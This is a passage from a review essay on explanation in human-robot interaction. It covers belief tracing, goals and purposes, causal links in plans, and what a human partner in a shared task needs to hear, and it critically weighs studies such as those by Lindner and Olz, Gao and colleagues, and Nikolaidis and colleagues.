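The survey has other limits. About 70 per cent of the volunteers were between 25 and 34, and all of them came from academia. They read about a robot rather than having one in their way, so they had plenty of time to consider a longer explanation. Each person rated all six explanations of an action, which may have made the bare ones look worse than they would have alone. Above all, the volunteers rated usefulness, and nobody tested their understanding by asking them to predict the robot's next step or notice that it was wrong about the door. A well-phrased explanation that cited the wrong belief might have scored just as high. The survey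 is decent evidence of what people like to be told, at least when a robot has surprised them, but not of what helps them deal with the robot.

### Building the explanation from the robot's plans

Wang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that produces explanations of the preferred kind for a belief-desire-intention robot. It uses the conditions of the plans that the robot has already adopted, and works as follows:

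1. Take the action to be explained and the plan it belongs to.
2. Collect the conditions of that plan and of every larger plan that contains it.
3. Go through the plan's steps, starting from the action, until one of them changes something in the collected conditions.
4. Return the conditions and the steps up to that point.

For the trip to the dishwasher, the conditions include dishwasherDoor(closed). The robot's next step, openDoor(dishwasher), changes this condition, so the algorithm stops there. In words, the result would be something like "The dishwasher door is closed, so I am going over to open it."

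The published formula mistakenly collects only the conditions of the larger plans, although the text describes the current plan's own condition as included. The closed door is a condition of the current plan, openDishwasherIfNeeded, so a programmer who followed the formula would leave out the belief most important to the explanation.

A condition collected in this way will usually pass the but-for test, because the robot would not have adopted the plan without it. But the algorithm never works out what the robot would have done instead. If the dishwasher were also full of plates, the explanation would mention only the closed door, provided the door had triggered the plan. It also leaves out the robot's inability to open the door while holding cups, which is a precondition of an action, not a condition of a plan. A person who expected the robot to go to the table first therefore has to work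 out part of the answer. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm only in a simulated household and did not test its explanations with people.

### Tracing a belief to its source

A person who hears "I detected a closed door" may want to know when and how. Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, describe a robot that can answer such questions. Their robot, a two-armed Baxter, rearranges objects on a table and stores what it knows as logical rules. One rule, for instance, is that putting an object on another causes it to be on the other. When someone asks about a belief, the software does the following:

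1. It finds the rules that have the belief as their conclusion.
2. It checks which of these rules have conditions that the robot also believes.
3. It adds those rules and conditions to a tree that has the original belief at its root.
4. It repeats the process for each condition until no further rule applies.

A branch typically ends with something the robot observed or did. In one sample dialogue, a person asks the robot why it did not pick up a green can at step 5, and it answers that a white block was on the can. When the person asks why it believed that, the robot replies, "Because I put the white block on the green can at step 4." It could give this answer only after it had learned the rule about putting one object on another.

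Some of a robot's beliefs are assumptions or inferences rather than direct results of what it observed or did. *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows) describes a simulated office robot that believes an encyclopedia is in the study. When someone asks why, the robot says that it first assumed the book was in the library, then saw it in the study, and concluded that it had been there from the start. A colleague who had carried the book from the library to the study in the meantime would recognize that this conclusion was wrong. If the robot had said only that the encyclopedia is in the study, which is true, the colleague would not have noticed the mistake.

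Mota and Sridharan tested their robot on 400 questions about real scenes, a quarter of them about beliefs, and compared the facts in its answers with the facts an answer should contain. For questions about beliefs, 96 per cent of the facts it gave were correct without the rules it had learned from experience, and all were correct with them. For questions about why it had taken an action, the rules raised the figure from 72 to 94 per cent. The test measured whether the robot retrieved the right facts from its own records. It did not involve listeners and could not detect false observations in those records. Baxter misjudged the relative positions of objects about 15 per cent of the time, and the software treats any sufficiently probable observation as certain, so the robot's answers do not reflect the uncertainty.

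Belief tracing also doesn't replace the but-for test. To explain why the robot did not take an action, Mota and Sridharan's method looks for a condition that made the action impossible. The kitchen robot could have gone to the table first, so the software would have to simulate that alternative to identify what was wrong with it.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

A language model can put a robot's perceptions into words without any stored plans or rules. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, using a four-legged robot that guides blind people. The robot's software lists the objects its camera detects, with the distance and direction of each. It passes the list to a language model, which writes a comment of at most eight words for the robot to speak.

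Two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people in eye masks followed the robot along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Each of them tried three versions:

- Obstacles only, with a comment every three seconds.
- Obstacles and the planned route, with a comment every three seconds.
- Obstacles and the planned route, with a comment every two seconds and a longer history of camera images.

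On a five-point scale, people's satisfaction with the explanations averaged 3.30 when the model had only the obstacles, 3.74 when it also had the route, and 3.26 when it had the route and the robot spoke more often. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the two versions with the route was statistically significant. That difference is hard to interpret because the versions varied in both how often the robot spoke and how many images the model used. The comparison between obstacles alone and obstacles with the route is cleaner, and it fits participants' comments that they liked hearing about an obstacle and then how the robot would get round it. With 12 participants, though, this result is only promising.

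Trust in the robot correlated strongly with satisfaction (0.95). It was highest for the less frequent comments with the route, but no difference in trust between versions was statistically significant after correction.

This design does not identify which obstacle changed the robot's path. The language model receives everything the camera detected, along with the route in some versions, and has to infer whether and how each obstacle affected the robot's movement. In one sample comment, the robot mentions a chair on the left and then says to continue forward, so the chair may have had no effect on the route. A blind person may still find the comment useful as a description of the hallway, even if it doesn't explain the robot's movement. Both blind or visually impaired participants valued hearing what the obstacles were, and one found "near" or "coming up" easier to use than a distance in metres.

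The same two participants liked the robot's definite tone, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But in the versions with the route, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Wording such as "I detected a chair" would make a comment easier to question, but it would use up some of the eight words available and might make the robot sound less confident, which these participants valued. It also would not have helped the participants who bumped into walls and support beams, because the object detector did not recognise these and so the language model received no information about them. To warn people about them, the robot would have to say before setting off that it can't detect walls.

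## What the action is for

A closed door explains the kitchen robot's trip only when combined with the robot's goal. The robot stops at the door because it has cups to load and needs the door open. A robot that had come to mop the floor could detect the same closed door and drive past it.

### Purposes, side effects, constraints and justifications

The purpose of pulling the dishwasher's handle is the result that the robot is after, an open door. Three other things can look like a purpose, or come up in the same answer:

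- A foreseen side effect is a result that the robot expects but isn't acting for. The open door will block the way to the fridge for a minute.
- A constraint is something the robot avoids while it pursues its goal. It takes the long way round the table to stay clear of a toddler on the floor.
- A justification gives a norm or value that makes the action acceptable. Blocking the fridge for a minute is all right because the household wants the table clear before its guests arrive.

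To tell a purpose from a side effect, one can ask what the robot would have done if it had expected the result not to occur. It would have had no reason to pull the handle if it had expected the door to stay shut, but it would still have pulled the handle if it had expected the way to the fridge to stay clear. A constraint differs from both because the robot could meet it by doing nothing. A justification may have played no part in the robot's choice. If a timer sends the robot to clear the table every evening at six, the guests can make the trip acceptable without being the reason for it.

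Observers who don't know a robot's purpose may assume a bad one. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch) describes earlier studies in which a person or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars. Without a sufficient explanation for the generosity, people imagined bad intentions and hidden risks. The explanation in those studies was that the person or robot had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues consider implausible for a robot. So a robot has to give a purpose that people can believe a robot would have.

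### One action, several purposes

The kitchen robot drives to the dishwasher to open the door, opens the door to load the cups, and loads the cups to clean the kitchen. All three goals are true explanations of why it drives there.

Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues design a companion robot around such levels in *Towards Self-Explaining Social Robots*. The robot has needs, such as social contact. It picks a strategy to meet the most pressing need, then actions to carry out that strategy. In their example, the robot drives towards a user on the couch, who asks why. It could answer "I am moving closer to you" (the action), "I wanted to get in contact with you" (the strategy) or "I was lonely" (the need).

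The levels help an observer predict different things. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. Likewise, an observer who knows that the robot is cleaning the kitchen can guess that it will look for another way to do so if the dishwasher breaks down. An observer who knows that the robot is about to open the door can guess where it will be in ten seconds and decide whether to step back.

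A higher-level explanation isn't always clearer. Stange and colleagues also imagine their robot driving to the balcony because the sun is out and it can charge its battery from sunlight. "I want to recharge" gives the robot's purpose, but a user who doesn't know about the solar charging will wonder why the robot is leaving its charger. The robot also has to explain that it believes it can charge on the balcony, because that belief connects its purpose to the action.

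### Reading a purpose off the plan

A program can often work out the purpose of each action in a plan, even though the planner's output doesn't include it. In classical planning, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A causal link (A, e, B) connects two steps of a plan when A has the effect e, B needs e as a precondition, and no step between them undoes e. To find the links, a program takes each precondition of each step, and each fact in the overall goal, and searches backwards through the plan for the nearest step that produced it. If no step did, the fact must have held at the start.

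In the kitchen, the robot goes to the dishwasher so that it can open the door, and opens the door so that it can load the cups. Loading puts the cups in the dishwasher, which is the goal of the plan. Following these links forward from any step gives its purposes, from nearest to furthest. These purposes don't include "to clean the kitchen", which is at a higher level than the plan's goal, so a program would have to find it in the robot's hierarchy of tasks.

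Several systems for explaining robot plans express causal links as purposes: the robot does A to achieve e, which enables B. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show how this goes wrong. A person asks a robot to serve a coke from the fridge and to keep coke in the fridge at all times. The fridge holds only one. The robot serves it, which empties the fridge, and then puts in a new one, which it can do only when the fridge is empty. Serving is therefore causally linked to refilling, and the explanation is that the robot serves the coke to achieve there being no coke in the fridge, which enables it to refill the fridge. A program that shortens the chain by skipping the middle step produces an even worse explanation, that serving the coke achieves there being coke in the fridge.

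The empty fridge is a side effect that the robot has to put right. The link between serving the coke and refilling the fridge has the same form as the link between opening the dishwasher and loading the cups, so the links alone can't show which effect the robot wanted. Preferring links that lead directly to a goal would help in this case, but not if the robot's goal were to get paid for serving the coke, because serving would then lead only to two further steps, payment and refilling.

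Causal links can also leave out a connection between actions. Lindner and Olz describe a robot that drives too close to a person and then apologises. The apology has no precondition, because nothing has to be true before a robot can say sorry, so no causal link connects the near miss to the apology.

Their repair separates facts that make a step possible from facts that make it necessary. Suppose a plan has steps A₀ to Aₙ₋₁, and the fact e holds just before step Aₜ. Then e is a demander of Aₜ if the robot, had e been false at that point, could have reached its goal using only steps after Aₜ. A precondition that is not a demander is a proper enabler. If there had still been coke in the fridge after the robot served one, it could have stopped there, so the empty fridge is a demander of the refilling. Likewise, if the robot had not come too close, it could have skipped the apology. The program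 can now output the explanation that serving the coke results in an empty fridge, which requires refilling it.

The test gives sensible results for the dishwasher. A closed door is a precondition of opening it, so a program that relied on causal links could report that the closed door enables the robot to open it. Under the new definition, the closed door requires the robot to open it, because the robot could have skipped that step if the door were already open. Having empty hands still counts as an enabler. This is the but-for test again, applied to a plan instead of a decision, and it too would miss both reasons for the trip if the dishwasher were also full of clean plates.

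Whether a fact enables an action or requires it can also depend on how the programmer words the goal. In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, a robot carries a chair from an office to the hallway. The chair's being in the office enables the move if the goal is a chair in the hallway, but requires it if the goal is an office without the chair. This difference could help an observer decide what to do. Someone who knows that the robot's goal is only to get the cups off the table can put them in the sink, but someone who knows that the goal is to get them into the dishwasher should load them or leave them alone.

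Lindner and Olz built the method into a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot started in an office and had to end up in a lab with the office protected from noise, which is why people keep the lab door shut. Its plan was to ask someone to open the door, drive through, and ask someone to close it. (The published list of actions omits the open door from the conditions for driving through, so taken literally, it would let the robot drive through the closed door without asking anyone.) Working out the links and the sentences took 120 milliseconds. Longer plans could take far longer, because deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

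The robot's goal description does not distinguish the purpose of the trip from a constraint on it. The robot is driving to get to the lab. Keeping the office quiet is a constraint, because the office was quiet from the start and would have stayed quiet if the robot had not moved. A program could roughly separate the two by checking which goals already held before the plan began.

Lindner and Olz leave open how to tell which action a robot did for a purpose when more than one action achieves it. If a robot serves coffee and water to someone who wanted a drink, each achieves the goal of having served a drink, and nothing in the plan shows which one the robot served for that reason. They suggest that the robot would need to know that people have water with their coffee and not the other way round. They also relied on their own intuitions to judge which explanations sound wrong and did not ask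 listeners, though few people would probably defend the explanation about the coke.

### Whether people want to hear it

The best-known evidence that people value purposes comes from the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, with its 54 writers and 382 raters. For each traffic scene, the writers responded to four prompts about the blue car:

- Describe what the car did.
- Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal.
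- Explain how the scene influenced it.
- Describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Gyevnar and colleagues excluded the plain descriptions. Each rater watched one scene and judged 13 of the remaining explanations. The quality score was the average of three ratings, for how satisfying, detailed and complete an explanation was. The raters also judged how much each explanation dealt with the car's purpose, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws.

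The purpose rating predicted quality best. When Gyevnar and colleagues removed it from their statistical model, the fit score was 14,262, compared with 14,139 without the rating for the road and traffic laws and 14,108 without the rating for other road users (lower is better). In one scene, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. An explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

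This is weaker evidence for including purposes than it first appears. The same people judged purpose and quality, so a rater who liked an explanation may have been generous about both. On their own, mentions of the road or traffic laws correlated with satisfaction about as strongly as mentions of purpose did (0.32 and 0.31). Explanations people wrote when asked for a purpose did no better than those written when asked what had influenced the car. Both did slightly better than answers about a changed scene.

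The low rating of those answers is not a reason to avoid contrastive explanations. The prompt asked for changes to the surroundings, as in "if nobody had been crossing, the car would have driven on". Gyevnar and colleagues note that a counterfactual can also change the action. For example, if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians. This counterfactual shows what the stop was for.

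In the kitchen survey, by contrast, explanations that gave only the high-level goal scored 1.59 out of 5. The two results may differ because people learn from a stated purpose only when it is at a level they don't already know. The volunteers in the kitchen survey had read the order, so they learned nothing new from "I am cleaning up the cups." The raters in the driving study watched the car without being told where it was going. This interpretation also fits the explanations that Wang and colleagues recommend based on their survey, which leave out the order but include the local purpose of opening the door.

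The pedestrian example doesn't fit this account well. Anyone who watches a car stop at a crossing can see why it stopped, yet the explanation that gave this reason scored 4.8. Perhaps the raters were judging the explanation's general quality and not whether it told them anything new. A rival account is that a goal is of little use alone but valuable when given with the circumstances. In the driving study, 73 per cent of the rated explanations combined at least two kinds of content, whereas the high-level goal in the kitchen was given alone.

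*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that implements something close to the first account. The program arranges the robot's goals in a tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom, and finds an action's purposes by moving up the tree from that action. If someone asks "why this rather than that?", it leaves out every goal that lies above both actions. To explain why the robot went to the dishwasher rather than the table, it would leave out cleaning the kitchen and loading the cups, because going to the table first would have served both goals, but it would keep opening the door. The program needs no model of what the listener knows, because people who ask this question have usually taken the shared goals for granted.

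To test the method, Winikoff had people read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. The analysis covered 104 people, who got either full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation.

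Telling people goals they already know may be part of the problem, but the full explanations were also longer and contained more beliefs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the goals. People preferred the shorter version in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of those two, the program treated the question as why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so the shorter version left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that this was what people wanted to know.

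### Goals or beliefs

If a robot has time for only one short reason, it has to choose between saying what it wants and saying what it believes. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck compared the two directly with 468 people in the UK. Each person read 28 actions of a household robot, one at a time, with one explanation for each, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. One belief explanation, for why the robot prepared a meal, was "It was close to a usual mealtime". Everyone saw seven explanations of each kind, so the maximum total score for a kind was 49.

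| Explanation | Median score out of 49 | Median after subtracting the score for restated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 20 |
| Belief alone | 38 | 16 |
| Goal alone | 36 | 14 |
| The action restated | 20 | – |

People rated explanations with both a goal and a belief clearly above the others, and 64 per cent rated them highest or joint highest. These explanations also contained more information, which may account for some of their advantage.

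Beliefs and goals did not differ significantly in the original scores. Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for restated actions, to allow for people who like anything a robot tells them, and found that beliefs scored higher. But subtracting the same number from both of a person's scores can't change which is higher. The difference probably became significant because the second analysis left out the restated actions and so made fewer comparisons. At best, beliefs scored slightly higher than goals.

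These scores also bear on the conflict between the driving and kitchen studies. A goal on its own scored about 5 out of 7 per explanation, which counts against the rival account that a goal needs a belief beside it to be useful. The sample item about the meal mentions no order from the user, who would have had to guess the goal. The result therefore fits the idea that people in the kitchen survey had no use for a goal they already knew. This is not a clean test, because the studies used different actions and scales, and none of them varied what people knew about the goal while keeping the explanation the same.

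Earlier work doesn't show that one type of explanation is best in general either. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had a Nao robot explain actions that support people in managing diabetes, sometimes by its goals and sometimes by its beliefs. The 19 adults favoured goal-based explanations more than the 19 children did. According to Stange and colleagues, Maaike Harbers and colleagues found that people's own explanations of an agent's behaviour fit the categories of beliefs, goals and intentions, and that people prefer explanations with only one or two elements. An explanation could therefore include one goal and one belief without exceeding the preferred length.

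What an explanation must convey may also depend on how the listener is supposed to use it. *Changing users health behaviour intentions* reports on a conversational character that recommended four habits to students for managing study stress. When a habit required students to want something different, explanations based on the students' goals were necessary. Because these were not the character's own goals, the finding applies only loosely to robots.

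Malle's theory suggests why beliefs might have a small advantage. As Kopecka and colleagues summarise it, people can often infer a goal from the action, because most people want similar things in familiar situations, but they find it harder to infer a belief. If so, the advantage should shrink or reverse when a robot has an unfamiliar goal. Someone watching a robot line up cups on the floor can see the cups as well as the robot can, and mostly needs to be told what the robot is trying to do.

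### What the robot valued, and whether that was acceptable

An agent's goal and relevant beliefs don't always fully explain its choice. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, a colleague called Ann has decent coffee in her office, and a shop sells good but expensive coffee. The agent goes to the kitchen. It doesn't go to Ann's office because she is out, but it has money and could go to the shop. It chooses the kitchen because it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, and Winikoff calls such a preference a valuing.

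The kitchen robot would need a valuing to explain why it used the dishwasher if it could equally well have washed the cups in the sink. "The dishwasher is free" doesn't explain the choice, because the sink was free too. "I prefer the dishwasher" does, in a way, but most people would immediately ask why, and "it uses less water" would answer them. Winikoff's software can store what an option is better at, so the robot can give this last kind of answer. His experiment did not compare explanations with and without valuings, so it doesn't show how much they help.

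A robot that cites a valuing explains what it gave weight to, but the listener may think it gave weight to the wrong thing. When someone objects to an action on moral grounds, the robot needs a justification. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips study robots that can follow one norm only by breaking another, so some people will disapprove whatever the robot does. Suppose the kitchen robot interrupts a phone call because a pan is smoking. It could explain the interruption by saying "I spoke up because I detected smoke" and justify it by adding "Preventing a fire matters more than letting you finish your call."

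In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, Malle and Phillips found that justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. This held even for people who disagreed with the robot's action. Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for breaking the norm but credit it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

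The sample is large and the result repeated across experiments, but a robot can seem trustworthy without deserving trust. One with poor judgement could regain people's trust by citing a well-chosen value. Gyevnar and colleagues have a related worry that a company could describe a crash in terms of its car's purposes, and so draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

Most household actions raise no moral objection. If someone only wonders why the robot went to the dishwasher first, they need to hear about the door. A person waiting to get to the fridge already knows about the door, and may want to hear why the robot had to deal with the cups right away.

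## How the action fits a plan shared with people

Now suppose the person in the kitchen is working with the robot. The robot is taking clean plates out of the dishwasher while the person rinses the cups that will go in next. The person can see what the robot is doing and easily guess why. But they may not know when the rack will be empty, or whether the robot plans to load the cups itself or leave that to them.

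### What makes a plan shared

Two agents can work in the same room, and even adjust to each other, without sharing a plan. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers who walk alongside each other on a crowded pavement without colliding. Each responds to the others' movements, but they are not walking together. A robot that unloads plates while a guest makes coffee is in much the same position. If either left, the other would carry on with the same steps.

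Having the same goal isn't enough either. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) describes two strangers who each set out to paint a large bridge red. They start from opposite ends and don't know about each other until they meet in the middle. Two friends who decided to paint the bridge together might make the same brushstrokes, so the difference must lie in what they believe and intend.

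Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, spell out these beliefs and intentions in a theory that they offer as a specification for building collaborative agents. In their example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, a group needs:

1. A mutual belief about the recipe, which is a set of steps, with constraints on them, that adds up to the whole job. The recipe can be incomplete.
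2. An intention on each member's part that the whole job gets done and that the others succeed in their steps.
3. Plans for the steps, some belonging to one member and some to several.

Kate can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, because he is the one making it. But she can intend that he be able to make it, and this gives her a reason not to take the only pan when he needs it. She doesn't have to know the details of his recipe, as long as the two of them notice such conflicts.

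Partners also need a way to deal with news that only one of them has. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part for as long as the other does. If B pulls over because of car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on without him.

Levesque and colleagues avoid this with what they call a joint persistent goal. Two agents have such a goal p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both of them want it. (A belief is mutual if both hold it, both believe that the other holds it, and so on.) Each must also keep a weak goal of p until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it has gone. An agent has a weak goal of p in any of these situations:

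- It doesn't believe that p is true, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants this to become a mutual belief.
- It believes that p can never be true, and it wants this to become a mutual belief.

An agent that privately discovers that a shared job is finished or impossible can stop working on it, but is still committed to telling its partner. If the dishwasher rack jams, the robot can't go back to its charger without telling the person it is working with.

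Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. If two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each intends that they go together, partly through the other's intention to do so and through compatible plans. This rules out taking one's companion there by force. Each will normally keep the intention only as long as the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

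In all three theories, a shared plan requires certain beliefs and intentions as well as a division of steps. A planner can divide a job between a robot and a person who knows nothing about it, but the result would have the form of a shared plan and lack those beliefs and intentions.

### What a partner needs to hear

Someone who is only watching the robot needs to know little more than what it is doing and why. A partner has to fit their own steps around the robot's:

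| What the partner needs to know | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Who does which step | "I'll clear the rack and you load the cups." |
| What must come first | "The cups can go in once the plates are out." |
| When to act | "I'll be finished in about 90 seconds." |
| What changes if a step fails | "If the rack jams, leave the cups in the sink." |

The robot has to mention a step that will get in the person's way, such as stacking the plates on the counter they are about to wipe. It doesn't have to explain how it will grip each plate, for the same reason that Kate doesn't need Dan's recipe. Failures can change who does which step. Grosz and Kraus point out that if a member can't carry out an assigned step, the group's plan becomes incomplete again and may need a new recipe.

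An example with specific times shows the value of such information. Suppose the robot needs 90 seconds to clear the rack. The person needs 60 seconds to rinse the cups, 30 to load them once the rack is clear, and 30 to wipe a counter, which they can do at any point.

| Time | Person who knows about the 90 seconds | Person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 seconds | Rinses the cups | Rinses the cups |
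| 60 to 90 seconds | Wipes the counter | Stands and waits |
| 90 to 120 seconds | Loads the cups | Loads the cups |
| 120 to 150 seconds | Has finished | Wipes the counter |

Knowing the time saves the person 30 seconds, which knowing only the robot's beliefs and purpose would not have done. The person can tell from "There are clean plates in the rack" and "I'm making room for the cups" that the cups go in after the plates come out, but not that there is time to wipe the counter first.

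The forecast saves time only if the person would otherwise have stood idle. Someone who started on the counter after 60 seconds, unsure how long they had, would also finish at 120. But a person who thought the rack was nearly clear might well hesitate, because wiping the counter could delay the dishwasher. Hearing "90 seconds" removes that worry, if the forecast is right.

Telling a partner all this also takes time. Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* (1991) that agents accept the extra effort of a joint activity because they expect to share the work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. If the person could load the cups in a few seconds whenever the robot finished, discussing the schedule would take more time than it saved.

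### Observability, predictability and directability

Researchers on automation describe similar needs as requirements on the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* adds that the participants must be able to predict one another. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, work with all three requirements. In the kitchen they come to roughly this:

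- **Observability:** the person can tell what the robot is doing, knows and intends, for example that it has six plates left and means to clear the lower rack too.
- **Predictability:** the person can rely on the robot's next steps when planning their own, for example that it won't put the plates back.
- **Directability:** the person can say "do the top rack first" and the robot does, and the robot can ask the person for things as well.

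An explanation can make a robot more observable and, if the robot then does what it said, more predictable. It can't make the robot directable, because a robot could describe its plan perfectly and still ignore the request about the top rack. But the description at least shows the person what they might want to change. Someone who learns that the robot is going to load the cups can say they would rather do it themselves because one is cracked.

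A robot can also become more predictable without saying anything, by choosing the plan its partner expects. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, wrote a planner that minimises the cost of the joint plan plus a penalty for how far that plan is from the one the person expects. They tried it on a simulated disaster site, where a person tells a robot which place to search next and the robot detects blocked paths the person doesn't know about. The planner learned from people's answers about whether each of the robot's actions made sense.

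On four test problems, 82 per cent of the actions in plans made by Zakershahrak and Zhang's method counted as making sense, compared with 67 per cent for a standard planner and 81 per cent for people's own plans. The whole gain over the standard planner came from two of the four problems. Zakershahrak and Zhang did not test whether teams worked better as a result. Matching people's expectations also doesn't help when the route they expect is blocked, and the robot then has to tell them it is blocked.

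### A robot that models both minds

In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) describe a virtual kitchen robot that keeps track of its partner's plan as well as its own. It works like this:

1. The robot breaks the job into subtasks and divides them between itself and the person so that the team finishes as early as possible.
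2. It reads off from this schedule what each of them should be doing now.
3. It watches how the person moves, and simulates how they would move if they were working on each of the possible subtasks.
4. It updates the probability that the person has each subtask in mind.
5. If the probability of the scheduled subtask falls below a threshold, it gives an explanation.
6. If the person does something else anyway, it draws up a new schedule around that.

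The update in step 4 is

P_new(m) = (1/Z) · e^(−d/T) · λⁿ · P_old(m)

where m is what the person might have in mind and d is the difference between their observed movement and the simulated one. T sets how heavily a mismatch counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The number n counts how often the robot has already explained m, and λ is greater than one. A robot that has explained a step therefore becomes more confident that the person has taken it in.

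Each explanation covers both the robot and the person. When they are making a salad, the robot says that its current goal is to prepare the lettuce and that the person's expected goal is to get the plate. It then names the action each should be performing and shows pictures of the scene before and after an action. The explanation contains almost no reasons, so a person who wanted to fetch more lettuce would learn that the robot expected them to fetch the plate, but not why the plate should come first.

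To test the robot, Gao and colleagues had students work with it in a video game to make two orders of apple juice. They explained the job to everyone beforehand, so the robot's explanations mainly had to help with who should do what and when. One group got no explanations. A second group got one whenever the student had done nothing for 9.3 seconds. For the third, the robot used its model of the student's mind to decide when to give an explanation.

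The analysis included 27 of the 29 students, with 10 in each of the two groups that received explanations and 7 in the group that did not. On the first order, completion times did not differ significantly overall between the groups (p = 0.152). In a follow-up comparison, teams with the mind model were faster than teams without explanations (p = 0.044), but not significantly faster than teams with the 9.3-second rule. On the second order, the groups did not differ, probably because everyone had learned the job by then.

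Gao and colleagues take this as confirming that the explanations made teams faster, which overstates the evidence. However, they left out two students in the group without explanations who got completely lost, which made that group look better than it was. A modest benefit for beginners seems plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

The ratings were clearer, with students finding the robot significantly more helpful and the team more efficient with the mind model than in either of the other groups. The comparison with the 9.3-second rule is more interesting because the main difference was when the robot spoke. A rule that waits for a pause can interrupt people who are thinking and miss people who are busy doing the wrong thing.

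### Telling people what to do or telling them why

If partners mainly need to know their next step, a robot could simply give orders. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues compared orders with reasons in an online task. A person and a robot called HERB had to carry a table out of a room, and the person clicked buttons to rotate it. It was better for HERB to end up facing the door, because its camera pointed forwards. The starting position made the opposite rotation look quicker, and the researchers analysed only people who initially preferred it. The table didn't move while the person and HERB disagreed about which way to turn it.

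HERB estimated how readily each person gave way after a disagreement and, in some versions, how readily they followed commands. It used these estimates to decide whether to insist, speak or give in.

| What HERB could say | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
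| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The main experiment, with 151 people, compared silence, the command and "I think I know the best way". The command did significantly better than the other two. "I think I know the best way" did not do significantly better than silence, and it seems to have reduced people's trust in HERB. One person commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". People trusted HERB about as much when it gave the command as when it said nothing.

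Two follow-up studies with 52 people each tested the other sentences. Mentioning the camera worked significantly better than "I think I know the best way". Nikolaidis and colleagues did not test it directly against the command, but the results for the two were close, at 94 and 100 per cent.

They conclude that telling people what to do appears to be most effective, but the main experiment compared a clear command with a very poor reason. "I know the best way" states no belief about the situation and no purpose beyond doing the task well, so it would hardly count as an explanation by the standards of the kitchen survey. The sentence about the camera is the kind of reason a robot ought to give, and one person who heard it said they had preferred going forward until they learned about the camera. Some people who heard the command apparently worked out a reason themselves, such as that HERB "wanted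 to see the doorway".

The task also favoured commands, because there were only two ways to turn the table, HERB was always right, and nobody lost anything by obeying. The percentages measure how many people went along with the robot, and those people might have followed a mistaken command just as readily. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a driving study in which messages about what the car was doing, such as braking, led to poor driving, while messages about why, such as an obstacle ahead, improved it. They point out that a driver can see the obstacle, whereas people working with HERB couldn't check what it told them.

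If a robot unloading a dishwasher says "please load the cups when I've finished," the person will probably load them. If it adds "the top rack is still full," the person can notice that the bottom rack is already empty and start there. A partner who knows the reason for a step can improve on the plan, so a few extra words seem worthwhile when there is time.

### When the robot stops

Gao and colleagues' robot stands idle whenever its next step depends on something the person hasn't done yet. An observer can mistake a waiting robot for one that has finished or broken down.

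Suppose the kitchen robot has cleared the rack and is standing next to it, waiting for the person to load the cups so that it can add the detergent and close the door. The explanations "The rack is clear" and "I want to start the dishwasher" are both true, but they make its behaviour more puzzling, since it could apparently load the cups itself. The observer needs to know that loading the cups is the person's step. A program that looks for purposes by following the effects of each action wouldn't find a purpose for the waiting, because standing still has no effect that a later step needs.

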